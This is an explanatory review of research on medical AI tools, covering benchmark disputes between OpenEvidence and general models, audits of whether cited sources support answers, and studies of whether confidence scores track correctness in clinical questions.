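Biased graders are a less likely explanation. General models wrote the candidate actions for NOHARM and graded its answers. Any resulting bias should have favoured general models, but the clinical tools won. In the *Nature Medicine* study, clinicians who didn't know which system they were grading preferred the general models, as the automated graders had.

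The source of the questions may have mattered more. The NYU queries came from clinicians already using a general-purpose chatbot, and some may have asked for things that a reference tool is not built to do. iatroX's *OpenEvidence vs ChatGPT and the Frontier Models*, a vendor's blog post, describes a preprint, Real-POCQi, in which OpenEvidence led on all five measures. The queries in that study came from OpenEvidence's own platform. In both studies, the winners were the kind of product whose users had supplied the questions. People learn what a tool is good at and ask it for that, so a hospital would learn more from testing products on its own clinicians' questions than from either ranking.

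### OpenEvidence's objections

OpenEvidence attacked the *Nature Medicine* study in a LinkedIn post. According to TechTarget, the company called the benchmarks "clearly ill-equipped to judge clinical decision support tools" and accused the researchers of an "obvious" conflict of interest and of neglecting data contamination, the risk that a model has seen the test questions during training. AusDoc's *‘Irredeemable flaws’* reports that the company also accused the researchers of bias.

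Contamination is a fair objection to MedQA and HealthBench because both are public. Vishwanath and colleagues added the clinicians' queries, which had never been public, partly because the reviewers had raised this objection. The general models also led on those queries. A conflict of interest could have influenced which questions the researchers chose, but it's hard to see how it would have changed the scores given by clinicians who didn't know which system they were grading. The objection about suitability is stronger. An exam question has one right answer and includes all the relevant facts, whereas a physician using a reference tool may need a source to read, and the study did not score the sources.

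OpenEvidence also criticized NOHARM. Fortune (2026) reports that Doximity Ask, a competing tool, ranked first on the benchmark. OpenEvidence's chief executive, Daniel Nadler, told the magazine that a rigorous method "does not allow AIs with perfect memories to ask for 're-tests'", and that the study had not passed peer review. In a press release, OpenEvidence (2026) repeated the point about peer review and advised taking the benchmark "with a grain of salt". The same release promoted the paper's finding about which tools physicians chose.

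Wu and colleagues disclose that one company asked for a repeat of the manual test because its system was being updated, and they report both results. They asked the RAG companies for API access that stored no data, and they kept 70% of the cases private. They also trained two models on the public cases to see how cheating would affect scores. Both models did almost perfectly on the public cases but not on the private ones, and none of the ranked systems showed that pattern. A company could still have learned something from a manual test, since a browser session may leave a record of the cases. But the dispute over first place matters little for safety, because the clinical tools' rates of severe errors did not differ significantly.

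In September, TechTarget's *OpenEvidence launches 4 medical AI models* reported OpenEvidence's claim that its new Darwin model beat Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash on four benchmarks, including NOHARM and MedQA. Darwin answered all 660 MedQA questions correctly, but GPT-5.6 Sol missed only about six, so MedQA can hardly separate current models. Darwin is a research preview that ordinary users can't access, and they get another new model, Osler, by default. Neither published comparison therefore describes the product that most OpenEvidence users now have.

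Spichak, who covered the dispute for the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, notes a lack of independent evaluations and of real-world data on whether either kind of product improves patient outcomes. OpenEvidence makes a related point about its own scores, which come from models working without a physician.

### Why a citation cannot reveal an omission

Both product comparisons found that omissions were more common than false statements. Vishwanath and colleagues labeled clinicians' comments on low-scoring answers by type of error, giving some comments more than one label. Of the 153 labels, 55 were for incomplete content, 33 for omission of safety-critical information, 20 for factual errors, and four for hallucinations or unsupported claims. OpenEvidence received 12 of the 33 labels for safety-critical omissions, more than any other system. These counts are rough because comments were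 optional and the researchers chose the categories after reading them, but NOHARM found the same pattern.

In the cefepime example above, the physician could open the sources for the dose and the monitoring and find that both fully support the answer. No citation would lead the physician to the missing call about dialysis, because the answer doesn't mention it. An automatic check of each statement against its source would also miss this omission, as would a confidence score for the dose, which can correctly be high.

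If the proportions in NOHARM held, a physician who opened every citation and caught every harmful recommendation would still miss more than 80% of the severe errors. In the formula from the previous section, the catch rate *k* for these missed errors is close to zero however often the physician checks, unless the physician also asks what else the patient needs.

Reading further in the sources can help if one of them mentions the missing step. A guideline on kidney failure, for example, would probably discuss dialysis within a page or two of its dosing table. But the search may have missed that guideline. In the test by Kim and colleagues, the 16 passages together covered only a third of the must-have statements, so a physician who read them all would still have missed most of what a complete answer needed.

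Finding an omission requires a list of needed actions that doesn't depend on the answer, such as a checklist, a specialist's knowledge or a second plan. Wu and colleagues tested an automated version in which one model revised another's plan. Review by a model from a different developer raised the F1 score by 2.6 percentage points more than self-review did. The gains depended on using a strong model for the final review, and some combinations did no better than a single model. A second model can detect a missing call to a kidney specialist because it works from the patient's case, not only the first answer's sources, but it may have the same gaps as the first model.

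## Audits of whether cited sources support the answers

A citation should let a physician check what an answer says, although it can't show what the answer leaves out. The check works only if the source exists, is the paper the citation names, and supports the sentence beside it. Auditors test this by comparing answers with their sources, usually without involving clinicians or patients.

### Four ways a citation can fail

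| Failure | Medical example | What a clinician can see without opening the source |
|---|---|---|
| The source does not exist | A cefepime study with an invented title and real kidney specialists as authors | Usually nothing |
| The source is the wrong paper | The PubMed number beside a heart failure trial belongs to an unrelated article | Nothing, if the displayed title looks right |
| The source is relevant but does not support the claim | An answer gives the shock energy for one type of defibrillator and cites a page about another type | Nothing |
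| The source supports the claim but is outdated or weak | An old guideline recommends beta-blockers after every heart attack | The date and often the type of publication |

Invented sources rarely look suspicious. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* describes fakes that were on topic, correctly formatted, plausibly dated and credited to real researchers. They are still easy to expose, because a search for the title finds nothing. A physician can spot a link to the wrong paper with one click, but has to read a relevant paper to find out that it doesn't support the claim. Reading doesn't expose outdated advice, because the old guideline does recommend the treatment. To recognize that it is outdated, the physician has to know what has been published since.

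*When fluency outpaces provenance* argues that citations, as usually displayed, often show only whether a source exists, and sometimes don't show even that reliably. They leave open whether the source supports the claim and whether it is adequate for the particular patient.

A single rate of "citation errors" can combine links that don't lead to the cited source with linked pages that don't contain the information. In *Prompt matters*, an evaluation of chatbot answers about a urological disease, two reviewers recorded these problems separately. One of their categories was for links that led to the wrong page when that page still contained the information.

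### SourceCheckup

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, tested seven models with a pipeline called SourceCheckup. (The first author is a different Wu from NOHARM's.) Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* (2024), which members of the team wrote about an earlier version, explains the steps:

1. The pipeline generates medical questions from Mayo Clinic pages for patients, UpToDate articles for physicians, and posts on Reddit's r/AskDocs forum.
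2. Each model answers the questions and gives its sources.
3. The pipeline splits each answer into single statements.
4. A language model compares each statement with the sources in that answer. The statement counts as supported if at least one of them backs it.
5. An answer counts as fully supported only if all its statements do.

The fourth step is lenient. If an answer cites the wrong paper for its cefepime dose but another paper in the list contains the dose, the statement still counts as supported. A physician who opens only the nearest citation could therefore find more mismatches than the published rates suggest.

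Physicians reviewed hundreds of statements and their sources to test the automatic judge. In the earlier version, GPT-4 agreed with the physicians' consensus 88% of the time, more often than the physicians agreed with one another.

The published version covers 800 questions and 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of answers were not fully supported by their cited sources. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements were unsupported and nearly half of answers were not fully supported.

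Search fixed one of the four failures, which was broken web addresses. In the earlier version, four of the five models often gave addresses that didn't work, but the model that searched before answering did not. Its remaining faults were harder to see. It stated that the criteria for gambling addiction apply equally to all groups, but cited a source that concluded the opposite. It also recommended 360 joules for a monophasic defibrillator, an older design in which current flows one way, but cited a page that covered only biphasic ones. The 360-joule recommendation could still be true, since that is a usual setting for monophasic devices.

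Unless GPT-4o's answers were very short, its unsupported statements must be concentrated in some of them. If each statement had a 30% chance of being unsupported, independently of the others, only 17% of answers with five statements would be fully supported (0.7⁵ = 0.17), but more than half of GPT-4o's answers were. If answers are of similar length, roughly 60% of the statements in a faulty answer lack support, so a physician who checks just one statement in such an answer has a good chance of noticing that something is wrong.

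The models did worst on questions from Reddit, where only 30% of answers were fully supported even when the model could search. These questions are often vague and span several fields of medicine. A physician's question about cefepime is more like the UpToDate questions, on which the models did better. All these rates are for models from 2023 and 2024, so they are weak evidence of how often current products fail.

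### More recent models and the wrong paper

In a *BMJ Open* audit from February 2025, researchers asked five public chatbots about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance, and requested scientific references, according to CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*. Pharmacy.biz's *Chatbots provide inaccurate, incomplete medical information* reports that none produced a fully accurate reference list. *When fluency outpaces provenance* warns against applying the results to ordinary use because the prompts were adversarial.

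Shin and colleagues tested much newer models in a preprint summarised in Yesil Science's *AI models fail at medical citations* (2026). Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote 270 reviews of cardiology topics with web search on, and the researchers checked all 8,050 references against PubMed. They found problems in 11.5% of GPT-5.5's references, 29.2% of Claude's and 29.6% of Gemini's. The rate did not differ significantly between heavily studied topics and obscure ones.

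Invented references made up only 0.6% of the errors, or about 11 references if the three models cited similar numbers of papers. In 77% of the errors, the PubMed ID was valid but belonged to a different article.

A model that gives the wrong identifier may still have named the right paper, which a search for the title would find, so these errors don't support Yesil Science's description of them as real papers cited for claims they never made. A physician who follows the link still lands on an irrelevant article and has to start again. The figures are also not comparable with SourceCheckup's 30%, because Shin and colleagues counted faulty references and SourceCheckup counted unsupported statements, so they aren't evidence that citation support has stayed the same since 2024.

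### Correct answers without support

Liang, Sheffield and colleagues (2026) measured evidence support in *Retrieve-Then-Verify for Evaluating Evidence Support and Hallucination*. Their team, mostly from the US National Library of Medicine, used 97 randomised trials from a Cochrane review of mental health programmes delivered by community and primary care workers. Cochrane's reviewers had already judged each trial's risk of bias, meaning how far flaws in its design or conduct could have distorted the results. GPT-5, o3-mini and GPT-3.5 assessed the same risks from the trial reports and gave a short reason for each judgement.

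For each reason, a BM25 keyword search then found the five closest passages in the trial report. GPT-5 labelled the reason as supported, contradicted, not found or out of scope, with a word-for-word quotation from the report.

Only 60 to 65% of the models' outputs had support, although most of the judgements matched the reviewers'. The abstract reports an accuracy of 90 to 98% across domains, on a scale that merges the categories into two, but the paper's detailed results show 78 to 83% in two of the five domains. Accuracy still exceeded support in every domain, by 11 to 37 percentage points.

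On the two-way scale, all of GPT-5's overall verdicts on the trials were correct, but only about 63% had support. Anyone who treated missing support as a sign of error would have got only false alarms.

Some of the missing support probably reflects the checking method. Support rose substantially as the number of passages went from one to three to five, the most that Liang and colleagues tried, so a longer search might have found more. Some correct reasons also can't be supported by a quotation, such as that a trial report never explains how the researchers concealed which treatment came next. GPT-5 judged its own outputs along with the others, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that relying on a single judge could introduce bias.

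The team also had GPT-5 redo the task with minimal reasoning. Support fell from 65.5% to 55.9% and accuracy from 89.5% to 77.7%. A company that chooses a faster setting to keep physicians from waiting may therefore lower both.

### Supported statements in wrong answers

The opposite combination is more dangerous for a patient, and *MedCite* (Wang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) shows how it can arise. The study tested ways of attaching PubMed citations to answers to biomedical questions whose correct answers were known. An automatic judge scored citation recall, the share of statements fully supported by their citations taken together, and citation precision, the share of citations that at least partly supported their statement.

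These are the results for GPT-4o, in per cent, on two sets of questions:

| Method | BioASQ: accuracy | BioASQ: recall / precision | PubMedQA: accuracy | PubMedQA: recall / precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieve passages, then cite them while answering | 92.6 | 53.9 / 57.3 | 75.6 | 51.3 / 55.3 |
| Answer from memory, then search for sources | 87.7 | 79.6 / 81.0 | 50.6 | 75.9 / 82.4 |
| MedCite, which combines the two | 92.6 | 84.9 / 83.9 | 75.6 | 84.5 / 89.4 |

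On PubMedQA, the model that answered from memory got barely half the questions right, yet the sources found afterward fully supported 76% of its statements. PubMed is so large that a search can find a match for many wrong or irrelevant statements, and a physician who opened these sources would find that most of them supported what the model wrote.

Retrieval before answering had the reverse effect on a smaller model, Llama-3-8B, raising its accuracy on BioASQ from 71% to 83% but lowering its citation recall from 59% to 49%. A buyer who compared only citation recall would have picked the less accurate version.

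MedCite retrieves passages before answering, has the model cite them, and then searches again for sources for each finished statement. This gave GPT-4o its best citation scores without lowering its accuracy, though about 15% of statements still lacked full support. Keyword search worked better than embedding search at the second stage. In one comparison, citation recall was 78% with keyword search and 66% with embeddings. For a statement about chlorotoxin, the embedding search returned a paper about calitoxin, a different toxin.

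For oversight, the support rate matters less than whether wrong statements lack support more often than right ones. Suppose two tools each produce 1,000 statements, of which 80 are wrong, and each has support for 86% of its statements. These numbers are hypothetical:

| | Unsupported and wrong | Unsupported but right | Wrong statements that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool A | 48 | 92 | 32 |
| Tool B | 11 | 129 | 69 |

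Opening every source would expose 60% of tool A's errors but only 14% of tool B's. For tool B, that is no better than picking statements at random. An audit that published only the support rate would rank the two tools equally.

### OpenEvidence's answers about medicines

None of these audits covered OpenEvidence. UW School of Pharmacy's *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (2026) describes a study of the tool by Jessica Bergsbaken and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Its dosing recommendations for a heart medicine contained mistakes, including a dangerously high dose. Asked a question related to managing a miscarriage, the tool summarised research that didn't apply.

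A working link can hide a mismatch between the source and the question, as in the miscarriage answer. To notice it, the physician would have to open the research and compare it with the question. The excessive dose is easier to catch for a clinician who knows the medicine, but that clinician has less reason to look up the dose.

The study can't provide an error rate. WHSLA's *Article of Interest* (2026), a post on a Wisconsin health librarians' blog, describes it as a review of the literature on OpenEvidence combined with specific questions about drug treatment, but doesn't give the number of questions. Researchers who choose their own questions can show that an error occurs, but to estimate how often, they would need a random or otherwise representative sample of what clinicians type into the tool. WHSLA highlights the study's attention to how the tool summarises its sources, a subject it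 considers neglected.

OpenEvidence said in its July press release that every answer is "sourced, cited, and grounded in the peer-reviewed medical literature". The release was not a reply to the Wisconsin study, and the answer about miscarriage could meet that description and still mislead a clinician. Bergsbaken recommends using AI tools alongside other resources.

### What automatic checkers miss

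Physicians can't audit millions of answers by hand, so automatic checkers would have to check most of them. These checkers are good at recognising bad references. The one that Shin and colleagues tested found 60 of 62 problematic references in a set of 270 and wrongly flagged about three of the other 208. *CITECHECK* (2026) reports 88.9% accuracy for a checker that searches for candidate papers and then compares them with the citation. At that rate, it would still misjudge about three references in a list of 30, though it was 5.7 percentage points more accurate than the strongest model that judged citations directly.

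A check that only confirms that a cited paper exists can give false reassurance. In *Citation Hallucination Determines Success*, Shi compared six systems that write medical research papers and found hallucinated references at rates from 2.9% to 36.8%. After an automatic step replaced bad references, the best system's citation score rose from 40.0 to 90.9. According to a critical review on PREreview, a site for comments on preprints, this step only confirmed that the replacements existed in CrossRef or PubMed. The replacements may therefore be unrelated to the sentences that now cite them.

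Checking support is harder, and the evidence on how well models do it conflicts. GPT-4 did better than individual doctors in the SourceCheckup test, but Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o agreed with doctors less than doctors agreed with each other. They used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Agreement on whether citations fully supported a statement was 0.83 among doctors and 0.41 between GPT-4o and the doctors, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The best model, a small one from Mistral, reached 0.62 with the doctors, and two checkers built for medicine stayed below 0.3.

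Part of the conflict may come from the choice of measure. If a checker and a doctor each mark 85% of statements as supported, they will agree 74.5% of the time by chance, so 88% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.53. The tasks also differ, because MedCite's judge had to recognise partial support. Partial support is common in medicine. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which the evidence partly supported 62.4% of claims. For example, an answer might recommend a lower cefepime dose and more frequent blood tests but cite a source that mentions only the dose.

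Text similarity, which some displays present as certainty, cannot replace checking whether a source supports an answer. Liang and colleagues compared the models' reasons with the passages retrieved for them. The median best similarity was 0.49 for supported reasons and 0.46 for the others, and the two groups overlapped too much for any threshold to separate them.

Splitting an answer into statements can also hide a mismatch between the patient in the source and the patient in the question, as when the woman in the cefepime case is given a dose meant for dialysis patients. The statement "give the dose once a day" mentions neither her nor dialysis, so a checker would correctly find it supported. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* proposes validating, tracing and correcting each claim separately. Correcting a claim to match its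 source makes the answer better supported, but safer only if the source is right for the patient.

A cited source may itself cite papers that don't exist. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports on an audit of nearly 2.5 million papers, in which the share with fabricated references rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. A tool could quote such a paper accurately and pass every check described here, because none checks the source's own references. At one paper in 277, this is still a small problem compared with unsupported claims.

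### From citation errors to patients

Audits usually weight every statement equally, so an unsupported remark about an infection's prevalence counts as much as an unsupported dose, although only the dose is likely to hurt anyone. A tool could improve its score by adding harmless, well-supported sentences to each answer.

An audit's result also depends on which questions the auditors choose and when they ask them. *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, an audit in neurocritical care, tested models without retrieval at one point in time, using one style of prompt on ten topics that a single expert selected. Its researchers warn that the results may not apply to other topics or later versions of the models.

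Estimating how many patients unsupported statements injure requires several numbers besides the count of those statements. Suppose 300 of 1,000 dosing answers lack support, 10% of those doses are wrong, physicians notice a third of the wrong ones, and pharmacists stop half of the rest. Ten wrong doses would reach patients. If only 1% of the unsupported doses were wrong, one would reach a patient. A citation audit can estimate the 300, but the other numbers depend on whether the answers are true and on what people do with them, including whether they open the sources.

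An audit also doesn't show what would have happened without the tool. The physician might have relied on memory, a colleague or a journal article, which can also contain citation errors. CIDRAP reports that, according to systematic reviews, about one in four references in medical journals contains an error. Many of those errors are probably trivial, such as a wrong page number, so the figure can't be compared directly with the rates for language models.

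## Tests of whether confidence scores track correctness in medicine

Most tests of whether confidence scores can help physicians find wrong answers use multiple-choice exam questions, which are easy to grade.

### Exam questions

Older models' confidence scores tracked correctness poorly. In *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) had 12 models divide 100 points of confidence among the answer options for each of 1,965 questions (655 originals, each with two rewordings). Confidence averaged 76.1% for right answers and 74.4% for wrong ones. GPT-4o had one of the largest gaps, 64.4% against 59.0%, but its scores had a standard deviation of about 15 points within each group. If the scores in each group followed a bell curve, GPT-4o's AUROC would be only about 0.60.

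Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, tested newer models on 2,000 questions, 100 from each of 20 specialties. Each model answered and then rated its certainty from 0 to 100:

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error (ECE) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 0.091 |
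| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 0.092 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 |

A constant label would have produced even lower calibration errors than 0.06. Claude's accuracy varied between specialties with a standard deviation of 4.7 percentage points, so labelling every answer 88.6% would have given an average calibration error of at most 0.047. By the same calculation, a constant label would have done better for all six models.

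Gemini's scores also appear to have been almost constant. If it was overconfident throughout, its average stated confidence was about 99.8% (90.4 plus 9.4), which leaves almost no room for lower scores on wrong answers. The paper's main results don't include AUROC, so they can't show how well any model separated right answers from wrong ones.

Calibration also varied by subject. The average error ranged from 0.041 for questions about skin to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were overconfident. Boie and colleagues did not control for question difficulty, so the subject itself may not be the cause.

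Smaller studies of GPT-5 have conflicting results. *A comparative study of four large language models in treatment decision-making* reports a strong correlation between GPT-5's confidence and accuracy in decisions about patients with hip impingement. *Comparison of GPT-5 and GPT-4o* also found a positive correlation on a Polish gastroenterology exam, but both models were markedly overconfident. *Evaluation of multiple generative large language models on neurology board-style questions* found no significant correlation (−0.09). GPT-5 makes few errors on a single exam, so chance could explain some of the differences between these results.

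### What a threshold would deliver

The test of nine models from 2024 by Bentegeac and colleagues gives enough detail to work out what withholding low-confidence answers would achieve. GPT-4o got 89% of the US licensing questions right, or 890 out of every 1,000. These are the results per 1,000 questions at the best cut-off for each kind of score:

| | Stated percentage | Token probability |
|---|---|---|
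| Answers the tool shows | 616 | 717 |
| Accuracy of those answers | 95% | 98% |
| Answers it withholds | 384 | 283 |
| Right answers among those withheld | 303 | 187 |
| Wrong answers it still shows | 29 | 14 |

With token probabilities, the tool would withhold 87% of the wrong answers and 21% of the right ones. This is better than the hypothetical score in the earlier model of human review, which flagged 60% and 15%. But physicians would have to look up the 283 withheld answers elsewhere, and about two thirds of those were right. The 14 wrong answers it still showed would all have the highest confidence, so physicians would have little reason to check them.

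These results are probably optimistic, because Bentegeac and colleagues chose the cut-offs on the same questions they used to measure performance. The cut-off for token probability also rounds to 100%, so tiny differences in probability determine which answers the tool shows. Still, *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) reports that error rates on PubMedQA and SciFact, a set of scientific claims to verify, fell sharply as models withheld their least confident answers.

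### Incomplete patient information

An exam question normally contains every fact needed to answer it, but a physician may start with only a few. Ren and colleagues tested how a model's confidence changes as it receives more facts. They used 171 synthetic patients, 231 dialogues between doctors and patients, and 181 exam cases without their answer options. Llama-3.1 and GPT-4.1 proposed a diagnosis after receiving 1%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the information in each case.

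Accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the amount of information. GPT-4.1's stated confidence rose too, and the correlation between accuracy and confidence was 0.98 to 0.99. But each correlation compares only six pairs of averages, one for each level of information. For individual diagnoses, the AUROC of its best stated percentages was only 0.63 to 0.68. The scores tracked the average improvement in diagnoses as information increased, but were much less useful for judging one patient's diagnosis.

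Ren and colleagues give an example of how token probabilities fail. A model wrongly diagnosed "anticholinergic toxicity", a reaction to certain drugs. The first of the term's five tokens had a low probability, but the rest were easy to predict once the model had chosen it, so averaging over all five gave the wrong diagnosis a confidence of 0.754. Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025) also distinguish the probability of a word from the probability of a disease in the subtitle of *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models*, "next-word probability is not pre ...". Pre-test probability is a clinician's estimate, before a test, that the patient has the disease.

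Repeated sampling has a different weakness, because a model's answers can agree even when the patient's information can't settle the diagnosis. A patient whose only symptom is fever could have flu, a cold or pneumonia, but a model may answer "flu" nearly every time because flu is common in its training text. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* used repeated sampling because earlier work had found it the best method for estimating confidence in medicine, but still found o1, Gemini and DeepSeek-R1 overconfident.

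Savage and colleagues compared token probabilities, repeated sampling and stated confidence on medical questions. Ren and colleagues criticise that study for testing only two or three methods, all rather dated. They compared 27 methods and found that none was reliably best. For example, the entropy of Llama's token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.77 on the exam cases but 0.50, no better than chance, on the synthetic patients.

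MedConf, a method that checks a patient's symptoms against a retrieved list, had an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.80. This was about 0.05 higher on average than the best alternative in each test, but that lead is uncertain because the paper gives MedConf's AUROC for Llama on the synthetic patients as both 0.722 and 0.772.

The researchers also let the scores decide when a simulated consultation should end. The program kept questioning a virtual patient until its confidence passed a threshold:

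| Confidence method | Average utterances | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 5.2 | 24% |
| Agreement among repeated answers | 18.0 | 30% |
| Stated percentage | 25.0 | 36% |
| MedConf | 17.8 | 36% |

The token score passed the threshold before the program had gathered enough information. MedConf reached the same accuracy as the stated percentage with fewer questions, but 64% of its diagnoses were still wrong.

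Training can help models recognise when a diagnosis is uncertain. *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis* tested this on hospital records. Models without fine-tuning recognised diagnostic uncertainty with an accuracy of at most 0.057, while fine-tuned versions reached 0.59 to 0.66. Even the best fine-tuned model would miss many cases in which the physician should gather more information before acting.

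### Agents that query health records

Some tools look up facts in a patient's record instead of the literature. Song, Jeong and Sung (2025), in *Trustworthy Agents for Electronic Health Records through Confidence Estimation*, built an agent, a program that carries out a task in several steps, on GPT-4.1-mini. It writes code to search the database and rates its confidence at each step. The model then reviews the question, the steps and the answer, and assigns a level of confidence from 0 to 4. The final score uses the probability of each level:

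C = Σ i × P(level i) / 4

For example, if the model gives level 4 a probability of 0.6 and level 3 a probability of 0.4, the score is (2.4 + 1.2) / 4 = 0.9.

Song and colleagues tested the agent on two databases of intensive-care records, MIMIC-III and eICU, with 580 questions for each. They then looked for the threshold that gave the most correct answers while keeping errors below a fixed share of the answers given. The results are shares of all questions:

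| Errors allowed among answers given | Correct answers, MIMIC-III | Correct answers, eICU |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 62.1% | 59.8% |
| 30% | 44.2% | 25.3% |
| 10% | 3.3% | 2.2% |

With the 30% limit on MIMIC-III, the agent could answer at most 63% of the questions, and up to 19% of all questions could still get a wrong answer. With the 10% limit, it had to withhold at least 96% of its answers. Many wrong answers scored as high as the right ones, so no threshold could remove the errors without also removing almost all the right answers.

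Two simpler agents with the same confidence method gave no answers under the 30% limit. All these results are best cases, since Song and colleagues chose the thresholds after seeing which answers were right. But they counted an answer as correct only if it matched the reference exactly, so some confident "errors" may have been differences in wording.

In one case, the agent was asked what "ac embl internl jug vein" stands for. The answer is an acute clot in the internal jugular vein, a large vein in the neck. The agent searched a medical dictionary, then procedure codes, then the individual words, and its confidence fell from 0.90 to 0.60 to 0.40. It declined to answer, with a final score of 0.499. Its proposed answer was "No result found", so declining did not withhold a wrong interpretation, although Song and colleagues present the case as preventing a possible misinterpretation.

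### Searching only when confidence is low

A tool can search only when the model's confidence is low, which saves time and avoids adding irrelevant passages when the model can already answer correctly. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (She, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Qwen2.5-32B. The model first answers without a search. The tool then computes the margin, the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely options. If the margin is above a threshold, the tool keeps the answer. Otherwise, it retrieves five documents and the model answers again.

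The researchers used 500 questions from each of three sets:

| Question set | Correct without search | Correct with a search every time | AUROC of the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (licensing exam) | 72.2% | 74.6% | 0.78 |
| MMLU-Pro, medical questions | 80.8% | 79.4% | 0.89 |
| MedXpertQA (specialist questions) | 14.8% | 26.0% | 0.51 |

Confidence scores distinguished right answers from wrong ones on the two easier question sets, where searching made little difference to accuracy. On the specialist questions, where searching raised accuracy by 11.2 percentage points, the scores distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

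She and colleagues drew five answers to each of 200 specialist questions and measured how often they agreed with the model's original answer. This agreement predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.52, because the model tended to give the same wrong answer each time. In the cefepime case, the model might choose the standard dosing interval with a probability of 0.80 and the correct one with 0.10. The margin of 0.70 would exceed a threshold of 0.5 and end the process. The model's confidence in the wrong interval would thus keep the tool from searching for the guideline that covers patients who pass no urine.

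Guessing probably explains part of the result. Each specialist question has ten options, so random guessing would get 10% right, and the model got 14.8%. If it knew some answers and guessed the rest at random, almost two thirds of its right answers were lucky guesses. Lucky guesses should score no higher on average than unlucky ones, so even a score that ranked every answer the model knew above every guess would have had an AUROC of only about 0.68.

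But guessing can't be the whole explanation. She and colleagues also tested five stronger models from 2026, which rated their own confidence on 200 questions per set:

| Model | AUROC, MedQA | AUROC, MedXpertQA | Accuracy, MedXpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 0.87 | 0.61 | 57.5% |
| GLM-5.1 | 0.84 | 0.54 | 45.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 31.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.54 | 0.41 | 41.0% |
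| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 30.5% |

All five models did far better than guessing on the specialist questions, but their confidence still poorly predicted whether their answers were correct. The paper concludes that the pattern holds for every model, but Kimi's confidence was useless on both question sets, and DeepSeek got only eight of the 200 MedQA questions wrong, too few for a reliable AUROC. The paper doesn't report how much searching helped these five models. It therefore shows that their confidence is weak on hard questions, but not that they would miss a large benefit by skipping the search.

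Recalibration didn't help, because rescaling the scores leaves right and wrong answers in the same random order. The best correction She and colleagues tried raised the AUROC from 0.506 to 0.507.

One study recommends searching every time unless someone has tested the confidence score on the kind of question the tool will face. For a drug dose, this seems right, since an unnecessary search takes a few seconds and a missed exception can injure the patient. But the study's tests used 10,000 documents from MedQA's training set, so the size of the benefit could be quite different with a clinical library.

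### When the search returns wrong evidence

Searching every time makes the confidence score depend on what the search finds. *When Evidence Conflicts* measured this with 920 yes-or-no health questions. Each came with two web documents, one supporting the right answer and one contradicting it. These are the averages for six small open models:

| Documents in the prompt | Accuracy | Calibration error (ECE) | AUROC |
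|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 0.151 | 0.67 |
| Correct one only | 92% | 0.057 | 0.81 |
| Wrong one only | 43% | 0.456 | 0.48 |
| Both, correct one first | 83% | 0.084 | 0.75 |
| Both, wrong one first | 71% | 0.168 | 0.65 |

When the models had only the wrong document, they were right less than half the time, but their average confidence was about 88%. When they answered only the quarter of questions on which they were most confident, their accuracy fell by a further two percentage points.

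The researchers then trained a detector to predict confident errors and combined its output with the confidence score. When the models answered only the quarter of questions ranked safest by this combined score, their accuracy was 33 percentage points higher than when they answered the quarter ranked safest by confidence alone. But the researchers had trained the detector on other questions that also came with only a wrong document. A version without this matched training had an AUROC of 0.46, slightly worse than chance. A clinical tool can't select the matching detector because it has no way to determine in advance whether its documents are wrong.

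### What multiple-choice tests leave out

The options in a multiple-choice question always include the right answer, so a model can't fail by leaving something out. A treatment plan may contain the correct drug at the wrong dose and omit the necessary blood tests, and a single confidence score can't describe all three. Omissions made up most of the severe errors in NOHARM.

The limited evidence on free text suggests that confidence scores track correctness poorly. In *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, models explained radiology findings to patients and rated their own certainty. The correlation between certainty and accuracy was at most 0.124, and the models presented 88.4% of their most serious errors with high confidence. That share was 61.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 100% for Grok. These models are old, and newer ones may do better.

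A threshold chosen at one hospital may also fail at another. In the health-record test, the same agent with the same 30% error limit correctly answered 44% of the questions on one database but only 25% on the other, even though Song and colleagues could choose a separate threshold for each. Hospitals use different abbreviations, record different details and treat different patients, and any of these differences could change how often an answer scored 0.9 is correct.

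Changing the prompt can have the same effect within a single hospital. *Evaluating large language models for diagnostic reasoning from unstructured clinical narratives* asked models where in the brain patients' epileptic seizures began. Adding solved examples to the prompt raised average confidence by about 14%, and adding an epilepsy specialist's reasoning raised it by 21%. The paper warns that high confidence does not guarantee a correct answer. If a developer rewrites a tool's prompt, more answers may pass the old confidence threshold even if accuracy hasn't improved as much.

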